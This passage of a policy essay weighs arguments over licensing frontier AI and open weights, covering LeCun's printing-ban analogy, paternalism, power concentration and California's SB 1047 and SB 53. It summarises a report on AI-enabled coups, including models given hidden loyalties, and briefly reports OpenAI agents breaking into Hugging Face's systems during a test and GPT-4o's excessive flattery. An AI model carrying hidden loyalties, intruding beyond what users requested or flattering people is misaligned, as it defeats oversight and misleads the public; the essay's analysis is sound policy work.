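Howard's argument is stronger on open weights. Anderljung and colleagues suggested holding back the weights of potentially dangerous models until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible". Since enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, a dangerous open model might never meet that condition. Howard and Amodei both start from the fact that a developer loses control of a model by publishing it. Amodei concludes that developers shouldn't publish dangerous models, while Howard concludes that, under a rule against publishing them, only those rich enough to train such models or unscrupulous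 enough to steal them would have them.

Some of the concentration that critics feared might have happened without licensing. OpenAI was already withholding GPT-4's weights, though no licence required it to. Howard listed other forces that favour large firms, such as Google's data, in-house chips and data centres. Critics can blame a licence only for the concentration it adds, which depends on how many developers would otherwise have published frontier models.

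Howard seems to claim both that a licence would fail to control AI and that it would control AI too well. These claims are consistent if the licence mainly binds people who obey the law. A university would comply and a criminal gang wouldn't, so the licence would restrict more defenders than attackers.

Howard proposed regulating how people use models instead, by holding misusers liable, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protecting the infrastructure itself. He wrote that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, so the disagreement is about whether such measures are enough. Howard said they could be enough, because a model harms nobody until someone uses it. That is true, but people can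 use a model before its release, since employees run it internally and a thief could run it too.

He also thought there was plenty of time to learn more before legislating. He cited an estimate, which now looks far too low, that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043.

### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a post by Kapoor and Narayanan on AI as Normal Technology, first argues that malicious developers can ignore the licensing requirement and train a model anyway. A government could make data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing power. But the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so the government would have to watch more and more people.

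Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image-recognition system of fixed quality fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also cited Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, which took 384 chips 60 days to train. They put the cost below $1 million, although the hourly prices they quoted imply a cost of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million before bulk discounts. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

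Amodei's figures give a similar answer. Suppose that a model costs $100 million to train, which was Howard's estimate for GPT-4, and that a licence stops being enforceable once the same model costs $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of years this takes is

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

If algorithms double in efficiency every year and chips double in speed every one to two years at the same price, *r* is about 2.8 to 4, and the licence lasts 3.3 to 4.4 years. At the slower rate in the image-recognition example, where *r* is about 1.7, it lasts 8.5 years.

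A delay of a few years could still be useful if people used the time to prepare, and supporters can reply that each new generation of models would get its own delay. François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher, called limits on the size of models pointless in a post quoted by Willison (2023), comparing them to limits on the number of transistors in electronics. He was arguing that such limits would be futile, and most of what Kapoor and Narayanan say about enforcement is also an argument about futility. Anderljung and colleagues conceded part of this argument, writing that if millions of people could train dangerous models, governments might have to concentrate on regulating use and defending against misuse.

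Evasion would be clear if unlicensed developers trained models above the threshold, or if thieves ran copies of licensed ones. To show that the licence had backfired, a critic would also need evidence that it had held back defenders more than attackers. Congress never passed a licensing law, so no direct test exists. But the escape routes people described in 2023 have turned out very differently.

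Howard thought volunteers might pool their gaming computers over the internet to train large models. Three years later, developers still needed huge numbers of specialised chips to train leading models, and these are hard to hide. No confirmed theft of closed weights was publicly known by the end of 2025. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has been a much bigger problem. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the answers of an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, fell short of the OpenAI model, but developers have since become much better at distillation. Requiring a licence for large training runs would do little to stop it.

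### Entrenchment and dependence on a few models

If a licence requirement entrenched the largest firms, fewer new developers would reach the frontier after it took effect, and some would give up because of the expense or the wait rather than because their models were unsafe. The obvious reply is that a company able to spend $100 million on computing can also afford a safety team. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller organisations, action against abuses of market dominance, and no licence requirement for models below the frontier.

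This reply works only if the boundary stays where it is. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulators might gradually widen their definition of a dangerous capability. They also expected regulators to need expertise found mostly inside the companies, which makes it easier for the companies to capture the regulator. Their remedies included independent experts and a waiting period before people could move between the regulator and the firms. Howard was unimpressed by the general idea, and thought that a board deciding who could build the most powerful technology on the planet might become the most powerful group in the world.

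Kapoor and Narayanan add that dependence on a few models is itself a danger. When thousands of apps run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. If every employer uses the same software, a job applicant rejected by one may be rejected by all. A few providers would also decide what people could discuss with a chatbot. The security problem could make a licence backfire, because the licence would create new openings for attack. The other two are harms to weigh against whatever safety it provided.

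Later events partly support both sides. Frontier models remained expensive to train even though no licence was required. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of training costs in the tens of millions of dollars, and by 2026 they were in the hundreds of millions. Most of the concentration among leading developers therefore has causes other than licensing. But developers of open-weight models stayed close behind. LeCun was right that open models could provide real competition, and a strict licensing requirement might have removed some of it.

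The evidence about capture is more ambiguous. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier request for a licensing agency. A company counting on a licence to shut out competitors would probably have kept asking for one. But the change also suggests that OpenAI's support for regulation was not very deep. Altman's October 2022 email shows that he did think about how to discourage rivals, though by releasing a model. Even a sincerely proposed licence could entrench the firms that proposed it.

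### Losing outside scrutiny

LeCun and Howard both feared that restrictions would exclude the people most likely to find a model's faults. Howard asked readers whether they would feel safer if only a handful of people at one company had full access to AI, or if the world's best academics in computer security and biological weapons had it.

In 2022, LeCun's employer, Meta, launched Galactica, an assistant for scientists. Scientists soon found that it cited papers incorrectly and made up journals, and Meta took it offline. The example partly supports LeCun, since outsiders caught the problem, as he would predict. But Meta could switch off the public service only because it ran that service, which supports Amodei's point.

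It would be good evidence for this mechanism if outside researchers found dangerous flaws in open models that company testers had missed in similar closed ones. Supporters of licensing can answer that a licence could increase scrutiny by making companies admit outside testers they would otherwise turn away. Anderljung and colleagues asked for independent testing, and so did Amodei, who also stressed that the testers' expertise matters. Anthropic had needed leading biosecurity specialists to judge the biological risk, and a larger number of less qualified people might have missed it.

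The comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Programmers can usually fix a flaw they find in Linux, but if an open-weight model turns out to give good advice on making a pathogen, researchers have no comparable way to remove that ability from the copies people already have.

Some scrutiny doesn't require the weights. Outside evaluators noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery in 2025 by using the hosted model. But they could not examine its internals to find the cause, and a licence that gave only official auditors access would still exclude most of the researchers Howard had in mind. Anderljung and colleagues saw a related danger, that regulation might burden AI safety research and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve. A well-drafted licence could exempt such research, at least when it uses existing models.

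### Moving abroad

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation could be "counterproductive" if AI companies moved to countries with looser rules. They suggested regulating which models people in a country may use, regardless of where the developer trains them. A company that moved abroad would still have to comply if it wanted American customers.

That should work on a company that sells access. It does much less about a foreign developer that publishes its weights, and nothing about a government that builds models for its own use. Amodei's 2026 statement suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. In 2023 he proposed securing the supply of advanced chips against foreign competition, to give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict rules on its own companies. His plan for testing therefore also depended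 on restricting chips.

Evidence that a licence had driven development abroad would include companies or training runs that left after it took effect, or foreign developers who gained ground because American ones had slowed down. Showing that the licence had also reduced safety would require evidence that the developers who benefited were less careful, because a company that moved and kept the same safeguards would hurt the American economy without making anyone less safe.

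Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified alongside Amodei, thought in July 2023 that people had slightly overstated the threat from China, whose developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. That judgement became outdated as Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, published some of the strongest open-weight models. The United States had no licensing law at the time, so their progress can't be an example of a licence backfiring, but it does suggest that an American licence or pause would have reduced the country's lead by more than Russell's account implied.

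The pause letter called for a verifiable pause that included all key actors. Such a pause would have avoided the problem, but the letter didn't explain how to bring China in. Bengio told the senators that they would need an agreement with China on basic safety rules, because both biological and digital viruses cross borders.

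## The charge of superiority and the danger of concentrated control

LeCun has kept complaining about who gets to decide, long after the licensing proposals that provoked the complaint. In the October 2023 Financial Times interview, he called the companies' supposed superiority complex "incredibly arrogant". He said the internet had flourished because it stayed open, despite similar early calls for control.

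By 2026 the charge had become harsher and more personal. In June, when the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, LeCun compared the order to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). In October he called Amodei "deluded" and said many people in AI safety had an agenda (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and devotes much of its effort to risks from AI. Amodei denies being an adherent.

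On 22 November LeCun shared a clip of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He wrote that, since GPT-2, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", which would keep Amodei in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism", meaning that it deliberately kept people ignorant, and likened it to the Ottoman Empire banning printing in Arabic to keep control of religious doctrine. He also described effective altruism as a messianic cult that wanted "to save humanity from itself" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

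These accusations are not very consistent, because someone who exaggerates a danger to gain control may not believe in it, whereas someone deluded about it does. The June complaint also had a different target, since Anthropic lost customers because of the government's order.

Amodei had answered the charge about illegal models four months earlier. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote in the July 2026 Anthropic statement. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said a ban on American businesses using open models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

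The testimony LeCun shared is consistent with this denial, because in 2023 Amodei asked for compulsory tests, not a law against open models. But a compulsory test could keep the most capable open models off the market, because their developers couldn't rely on removable safeguards to pass it. Amodei says the tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentions new training methods that might make them safer. LeCun's fear is therefore reasonable for frontier open models, but much less so for open models in general.

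### What historians say about the Ottoman ban

LeCun's comparison relies on a ban that probably never existed. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story that two sultans prohibited printing to a rumour in early modern Europe, which nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted and twentieth-century historians made standard. Schwartz's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), says the surviving sources do not support the claim. She believes European scholars arrived at the claim while trying to explain why the Ottomans did not print.

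One early European account says the Ottomans thought their sacred books would no longer be scriptures if printed, which describes reluctance rather than a law. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes the passage and reports the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that another early reference concerned non-Muslims printing in their Muslim rulers' language. Such a rule would be closer to what LeCun described, but Pearse treats the suggestion as uncertain. There was no general ban on printing, since Jewish printers in Istanbul had published a book in Hebrew by 1493.

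The best-documented restriction dates from 1727, when İbrahim Müteferrika founded a press in Istanbul. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing. The empire's chief religious authority approved the press too, but excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the interpretation of the Quran and the sayings of the Prophet. He also appointed scholars to check the printed books for mistakes.

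*Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars often ran the press, though many historians had described them as enemies of printing. Senior judges revived the press after Müteferrika's death in 1747, and a professor from a religious college was the first director of the Imperial Press, founded fifty years later.

The exclusion of religious books partly supports LeCun, because it covered the subjects he says the rulers wanted to control. But the same rulers allowed and praised printing on other subjects, and printing in Turkish and Arabic still didn't begin in earnest for another century. A ban can't explain why people printed so little on the subjects that were allowed.

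England would have been a better example. For much of the seventeenth century, printers there needed official approval for what they published. The Stationers' Company, a guild of printers and booksellers, helped enforce the rules while holding a near-monopoly on the trade.

Even a perfect historical example would not show how closely a model resembles a book. Like a book, a frontier model can pass on what somebody wrote, but it can also find a flaw in a bank's software and write a program to exploit it. By saying "safety yes", LeCun seems to accept that some such abilities may justify limits.

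### Paternalism and harm to others

To say that someone wants to save humanity from itself is to accuse them of paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A state or individual acts paternalistically by interfering with another person against their will, on the grounds that this will make that person better off or protect them from harm. Laws that make drivers wear seat belts are a standard example. *Internal and External Paternalism* divides a similar definition into three conditions:

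1. Someone limits another person's liberty or interferes with their decisions.
2. They do so without that person's consent, or contrary to what the person wants or values.
3. They do so for that person's own good.

Most of the AI restrictions in this dispute aren't paternalism because they don't meet the third condition. Suppose a company refuses to give a microbiologist an unrestricted model because someone with that access might create a dangerous virus. The refusal may be insulting or mistaken, but it isn't paternalism, because it is meant to protect people outside the laboratory. The same is true of withholding GPT-2 to prevent spam and of the 2023 licensing proposals.

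The distinction matters because many people who object to paternalism accept limits that protect others. John Stuart Mill is the classic example. His *On Liberty* argues that the only purpose that justifies using power over someone against their will is "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not enough. This harm principle can permit restrictions on AI, but supporters of a restriction still have to show that the harm is likely and serious enough to justify it.

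Mill also considered the sale of poisons, a case quite close to controlled access. Poisons have legitimate uses, so a rule that makes them harder for murderers to buy also makes them harder for everyone else to buy. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because this would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He preferred that the seller record the buyer's name, address and stated reason. OpenAI's identity checks for security specialists resemble this record more closely than a short list of chosen partners does.

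Some possible AI rules would be paternalistic. Examples would be requiring chatbots to refuse to discuss an adult's symptoms in case the person misunderstands the answer, or banning adults from using companion chatbots because they might become too attached.

Dworkin's earlier essay *Paternalism* distinguishes "pure" paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from "impure" paternalism, which also restricts others. A ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. A ban on selling companion chatbots would be impure for the same reason. Dworkin separates such rules from ordinary protection against harm to others by asking whether the people at risk could avoid the harm if they chose. A smoker can stop smoking, but someone who never uses AI could still catch a virus that another person designed with it.

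Proposals to ban the most advanced AI are harder to classify, because they would protect everyone, including people willing to take the risk. Such a ban would be paternalistic if only volunteers were in danger, but the systems that worry its supporters could kill people who never agreed to the risk. LeCun's phrase implies that humanity is like one person making a choice about their own life, when a few developers would be choosing for everyone else.

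### Better judgement, profit and accountability

Suber (1999) points out in *Paternalism* that paternalists suppose they can decide more wisely than the people they restrict. People who restrict AI to protect others often suppose that they are better judges of its risks. LeCun could therefore drop the charge of paternalism and make the stronger complaint that the companies restricting access claim better judgement than everyone else, profit from the restriction, and are not accountable to the people it affects.

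Mill's argument for free discussion can help assess the claim to better judgement. He wrote that silencing a discussion assumes infallibility. He answered the objection that people must act on their best judgement, even though they might be wrong, by saying that they are entitled to that confidence only while others remain free to prove them wrong. When a company withholds a model because it considers the model too dangerous, outsiders may need the model to check whether that is true. Independent testers can solve much of this problem, provided that the company doesn't choose them all or decide what they may publish.

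A developer that publishes a powerful model's weights also relies on its own judgement, may profit from the decision, and doesn't answer to the people misuse might hurt. It can't reverse the decision, while a company that wrongly withholds a model can release it later. So the complaint about accountability supports outside authority over both publishing and withholding more than it supports openness. An elected government would be better placed than a company to exercise that authority, although it doesn't answer to foreigners its rules shut out.

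The complaint about profit doesn't refute the point that nobody can recall published weights, which would be true even if Amodei wanted only a monopoly. But a conflict of interest does matter when people have to take a company's word for something, and a simple probability calculation shows how much.

The odds that a claim is true, after someone has asserted it, are

new odds = old odds × P(assertion if true) / P(assertion if false)

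Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A neutral expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning should raise the chance from 30% to about 79%. A company that sells a competing closed model might warn about it 95% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. The company's warning should raise the chance from 30% to only about 40%.

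If a company would be equally likely to warn that its model was dangerous whether the model was dangerous or safe, the warning isn't evidence of either. By the same reasoning, a statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Amodei opposed a ban that he said would protect American AI companies from competition.

Anthropic has a large financial interest, since it sells access to closed models and, Faisal reports, had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public the week before his article. Yet this interest doesn't explain its position very well. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the July letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, although they rely on the same business model. Days before, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite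 against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as siding with Anthropic. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or the letter may have been mild enough to sign without giving anything up.

The other side has interests too. Jensen Huang, who led the letter, runs Nvidia. The company sells the chips that open models run on and has acquired Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. LeCun was at Meta when he first made the charge and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that favours open source and raised €1 billion in 2026. Readers should discount all of their testimony somewhat and give more weight to evidence that people without a stake can check.

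### Who would hold the power

LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He expects people to ask an AI assistant instead of using search engines and websites directly. He told Fast Company Middle East that such an assistant should be open source and transparent "because there's going to be a lot riding on it". A company that controlled everyone's assistant could influence what people read, buy and believe, even if it meant well. LeCun compares having a variety of assistants to having a variety of newspapers, so that people don't need to trust any one of them completely.

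In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. He doesn't think this will leave only a few companies, and he says open models are only a partial remedy because running them also takes chips. If a government with a million chips and a campaign group with ten download the same model, the government can run 100,000 times as many copies.

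An extreme version of the worry is that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who try to seize power have usually needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and coups have failed when enough of them refused. AI systems that could do this work would weaken that check. The report considers three ways it might happen:

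- A head of state or a general replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone at a developer gives a model a hidden loyalty, which remains after the army or government adopts it.
- A few people in a company or government keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

Controlled access could make the third route easier, particularly if the public doesn't know how capable a withheld model is. A restriction meant to prevent catastrophic misuse would backfire in the strict sense if it allowed the people holding the model to commit that misuse. But these arguments are hypothetical, and nobody has yet taken over a country this way. The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* include checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to powerful capabilities. A developer could do both without publishing any weights.

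These remedies would not help someone whose own government is the threat. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident in a country such as Iran who needs an AI model to plan the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. Her government might demand them from the company, or a spy might steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since many people under authoritarian governments don't have a bank card the company accepts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody else needs to see her questions.

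Gladstein's foundation has worked with dozens of activists, and he has seen people build apps to help the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. Such uses are probably the best argument for open weights, because no company's promise can give dissidents as much privacy as open weights can.

It supports open models of a certain ability, though, not necessarily the publication of every model. Planning a protest doesn't require knowing how to make a virus. In his statement, Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models from testing altogether, so in principle he and Gladstein could both get much of what they want. But Gladstein says models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. Building secure communication tools also requires programming skill, which overlaps with the skill needed for hacking.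 A limit on ability might therefore exclude some of the models that would help activists most. The secret police could also download any model that dissidents could, and run it on far more chips.

### Whether wider distribution would balance power

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended wide access to powerful AI in the *Wall Street Journal* by calling a balance of power "the foundation of safety". David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that nobody should assume such a balance would emerge. During the Cold War, experts spent careers trying to work out how two nuclear powers could avoid destroying each other, while spreading dangerous AI capabilities could involve 8.3 billion people. Wroe thinks there could be a period of severe damage even if defenders eventually caught up. He notes that Zuckerberg made an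 exception for biological threats.

Wroe compares the proposal to giving everyone a very big gun. The comparison isn't quite fair, since an AI model can repair software as well as attack it, but he is right that a balance requires some way for defenders to keep up. How well they can do so depends on the danger. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, although many owners will be slow to install it. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Giving everyone the same model might therefore work tolerably well for hacking but be disastrous for biology.

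A ruler will find it harder to control what people know if more journalists and activists have good tools, even if the ruler has better ones. LeCun's case is therefore much stronger for assistants and news than for models that can help someone make a weapon. Wroe prefers regulation by accountable, elected governments. That is sensible for Australia, but it doesn't help Gladstein's dissident, who doesn't live under such a government.

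Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that a world of open-weight models would end with the state providing AI, an outcome he considers dystopian. If he is right, openness would lead to the concentration of power that its supporters want to prevent.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training a model and publishes the weights. Other companies can then offer the same model without having paid for the training, so they can charge less. If the developer can't recover its costs, investors will stop paying for new models, and the government may be the only organisation still willing to fund them. The government could then decide what everyone's model would and wouldn't discuss.

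This outcome isn't inevitable, because some companies gain from open models without selling access to them. Nvidia, for example, can pay for an open model and earn the money back by selling chips. A developer can also keep its best model closed for a few months and publish an older one. The risk Ball describes would be greatest if training costs kept rising and no company could make enough money in these ways.

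Some people would welcome a larger role for the state. Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* argues that a publicly developed model would be worth having even if it were somewhat worse than private ones, because it would give more people access to an important technology. It rejects the cheaper option of the government buying or licensing private models, which would leave the public unable to examine how they work or how companies trained them. A public model alongside private ones would reduce concentration by adding another supplier, and Ball's fear applies mainly when the state is the only supplier.

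Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, also answer the worry about concentrated control by arguing that nobody should have such a system. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that governments already prohibit chemical weapons and that one more prohibition would add little to their power. It calls for treaties that would stop governments from building superintelligence too. This would avoid giving one company or country control as long as every government complied, but a government that secretly broke the treaty could end up as the only one with superintelligence.

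## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

Congress never passed a licensing law, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that set conditions on training the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because the bill never took effect, we can't tell from it whether such a law makes people safer, but its final text is public, so readers can check campaigners' claims against it. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted other rules, which provide a little evidence about the effects of regulation.

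### What the final bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing power. It therefore did not cover a new model that a start-up trained for $20 million, however dangerous the model was.

Before training began, the bill required the developer to secure the weights, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a redacted safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and similar damage from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. The definition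 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which was a simple way to count only marginal risk.

The bill would then have required the developer to test the model before releasing it or using it internally, and would have barred both if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

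Under SB 1047, developers would judge for themselves whether the risk was reasonable, without needing a licence, and the Attorney General could sue those who judged badly. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, gave a new Frontier Model Division oversight of developers' risk assessments. The final bill replaced the division with a nine-member board that would approve changes to the thresholds and audit rules, but not individual models.

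The bill also required anyone running a data-centre cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

### Copies outside the developer's control

Under the bill, anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. The original developer remained responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

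The bill's definition of a derivative had a gap, which was probably a drafting mistake. It included a fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy fine-tuned for $600, which is what Alpaca cost in 2023, although cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove safeguards. Other clauses partly made up for this by requiring the developer's tests to consider how people might modify the model, including by removing its safeguards.

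The shutdown rule was narrower than many people thought. A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy "controlled by a developer", so a company that had published its weights would not have had to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. The bill would also have required large data centres to be able to cut off big customers, so someone running a downloaded model on a rented cluster could still have lost access.

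The duty of care went further than the shutdown rule. Developers could be liable for harm from models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The final text also required them to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks, and it didn't limit this duty to copies they still held. A company that published a model capable of helping with a biological weapon could therefore have been sued over what strangers did with it.

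The Attorney General would still have had to show that the developer broke the rules, for example by failing to take reasonable care. A court would have considered how the developer's precautions compared with those of similar companies. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus any damages.

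### What campaigners said about it

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued that the bill regulated a technology instead of its uses. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted legislators to regulate the blender and the bomb. LeCun made the same argument in June 2024. He said that holding developers liable for what other people built would end open-source AI platforms.

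Ng's description was broadly fair, since the duties depended on how a company had trained a model and applied even if its customers only used it to write emails. Supporters replied, as they had about licensing, that punishing the user comes too late to prevent catastrophic harms. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, so a law regulating uses would add little.

Some of the other criticisms were inaccurate, or became so as the bill changed. Fei-Fei Li, also of Stanford, wrote in Fortune that a compulsory "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on open models, in case their downloaded models disappeared. The final bill did not require a switch for copies outside the developer's control. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to predict misuse, because early drafts required them to make statements under penalty of perjury.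 Legislators removed the perjury provision in August.

Supporters exaggerated too. Wiener said the bill only required the largest companies to do the safety testing they had already promised. But it would also have required a yearly audit and allowed a state official to sue, neither of which was part of those promises.

Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said after the veto that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Anthropic decided, after amendments it had asked for, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. If the leading companies had wanted regulation to shut out competitors, most of them would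 have supported a bill like this one.

The most serious worry was about open release. The bill didn't ban open weights, and a company could have published a covered model that posed no unreasonable risk. But nobody knew how a court would define reasonable care for a model whose safeguards anyone could remove, so a cautious legal department might have advised against releasing even a fairly safe model. Supporters could answer that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on a model, and very few of those published their weights. But Meta did, and many smaller developers built on its models, so the bill's effect might have spread well beyond the companies it covered.

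### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's thresholds, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

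Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and thought the state might have to act without Congress. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

Wiener, quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, suggested that Newsom was criticising the bill for doing both too little and too much. The two criticisms are compatible, because a test based on size can miss a small dangerous model and also burden a large harmless one. Newsom's phrase about false security comes close to a backfire argument, but he would have needed to show that the law would lead people to take fewer precautions, and he offered no evidence of that.

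### The laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost test and most of the mandates. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Legislators removed outside audits and raised the annual revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million.

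According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular safety standard. It requires large developers to explain publicly whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each frontier model they release and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. A developer can publish a model's weights without the state's permission.

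New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act exempts open models from most of the documentation if their licence is free and their weights are public. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents, whether or not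 the weights are public.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁶, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ for the stricter duties |
| Small companies | Covered if they reach both figures | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue | Mostly outside it below $500 million in revenue | Covered |
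| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | No general yearly audit |
| Power to stop a release | Through the courts | None | None | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 soon proved narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't apply to the incident, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Most types of incident reportable under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report when a covered model did something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might therefore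 have covered the break-in if the model was large enough.

Newsom has changed his position since the veto. In November 2026 he backed recommendations for mandatory outside testing, safety standards set by the state, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. These proposals go beyond SB 1047 but aren't law yet.

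Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, none of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

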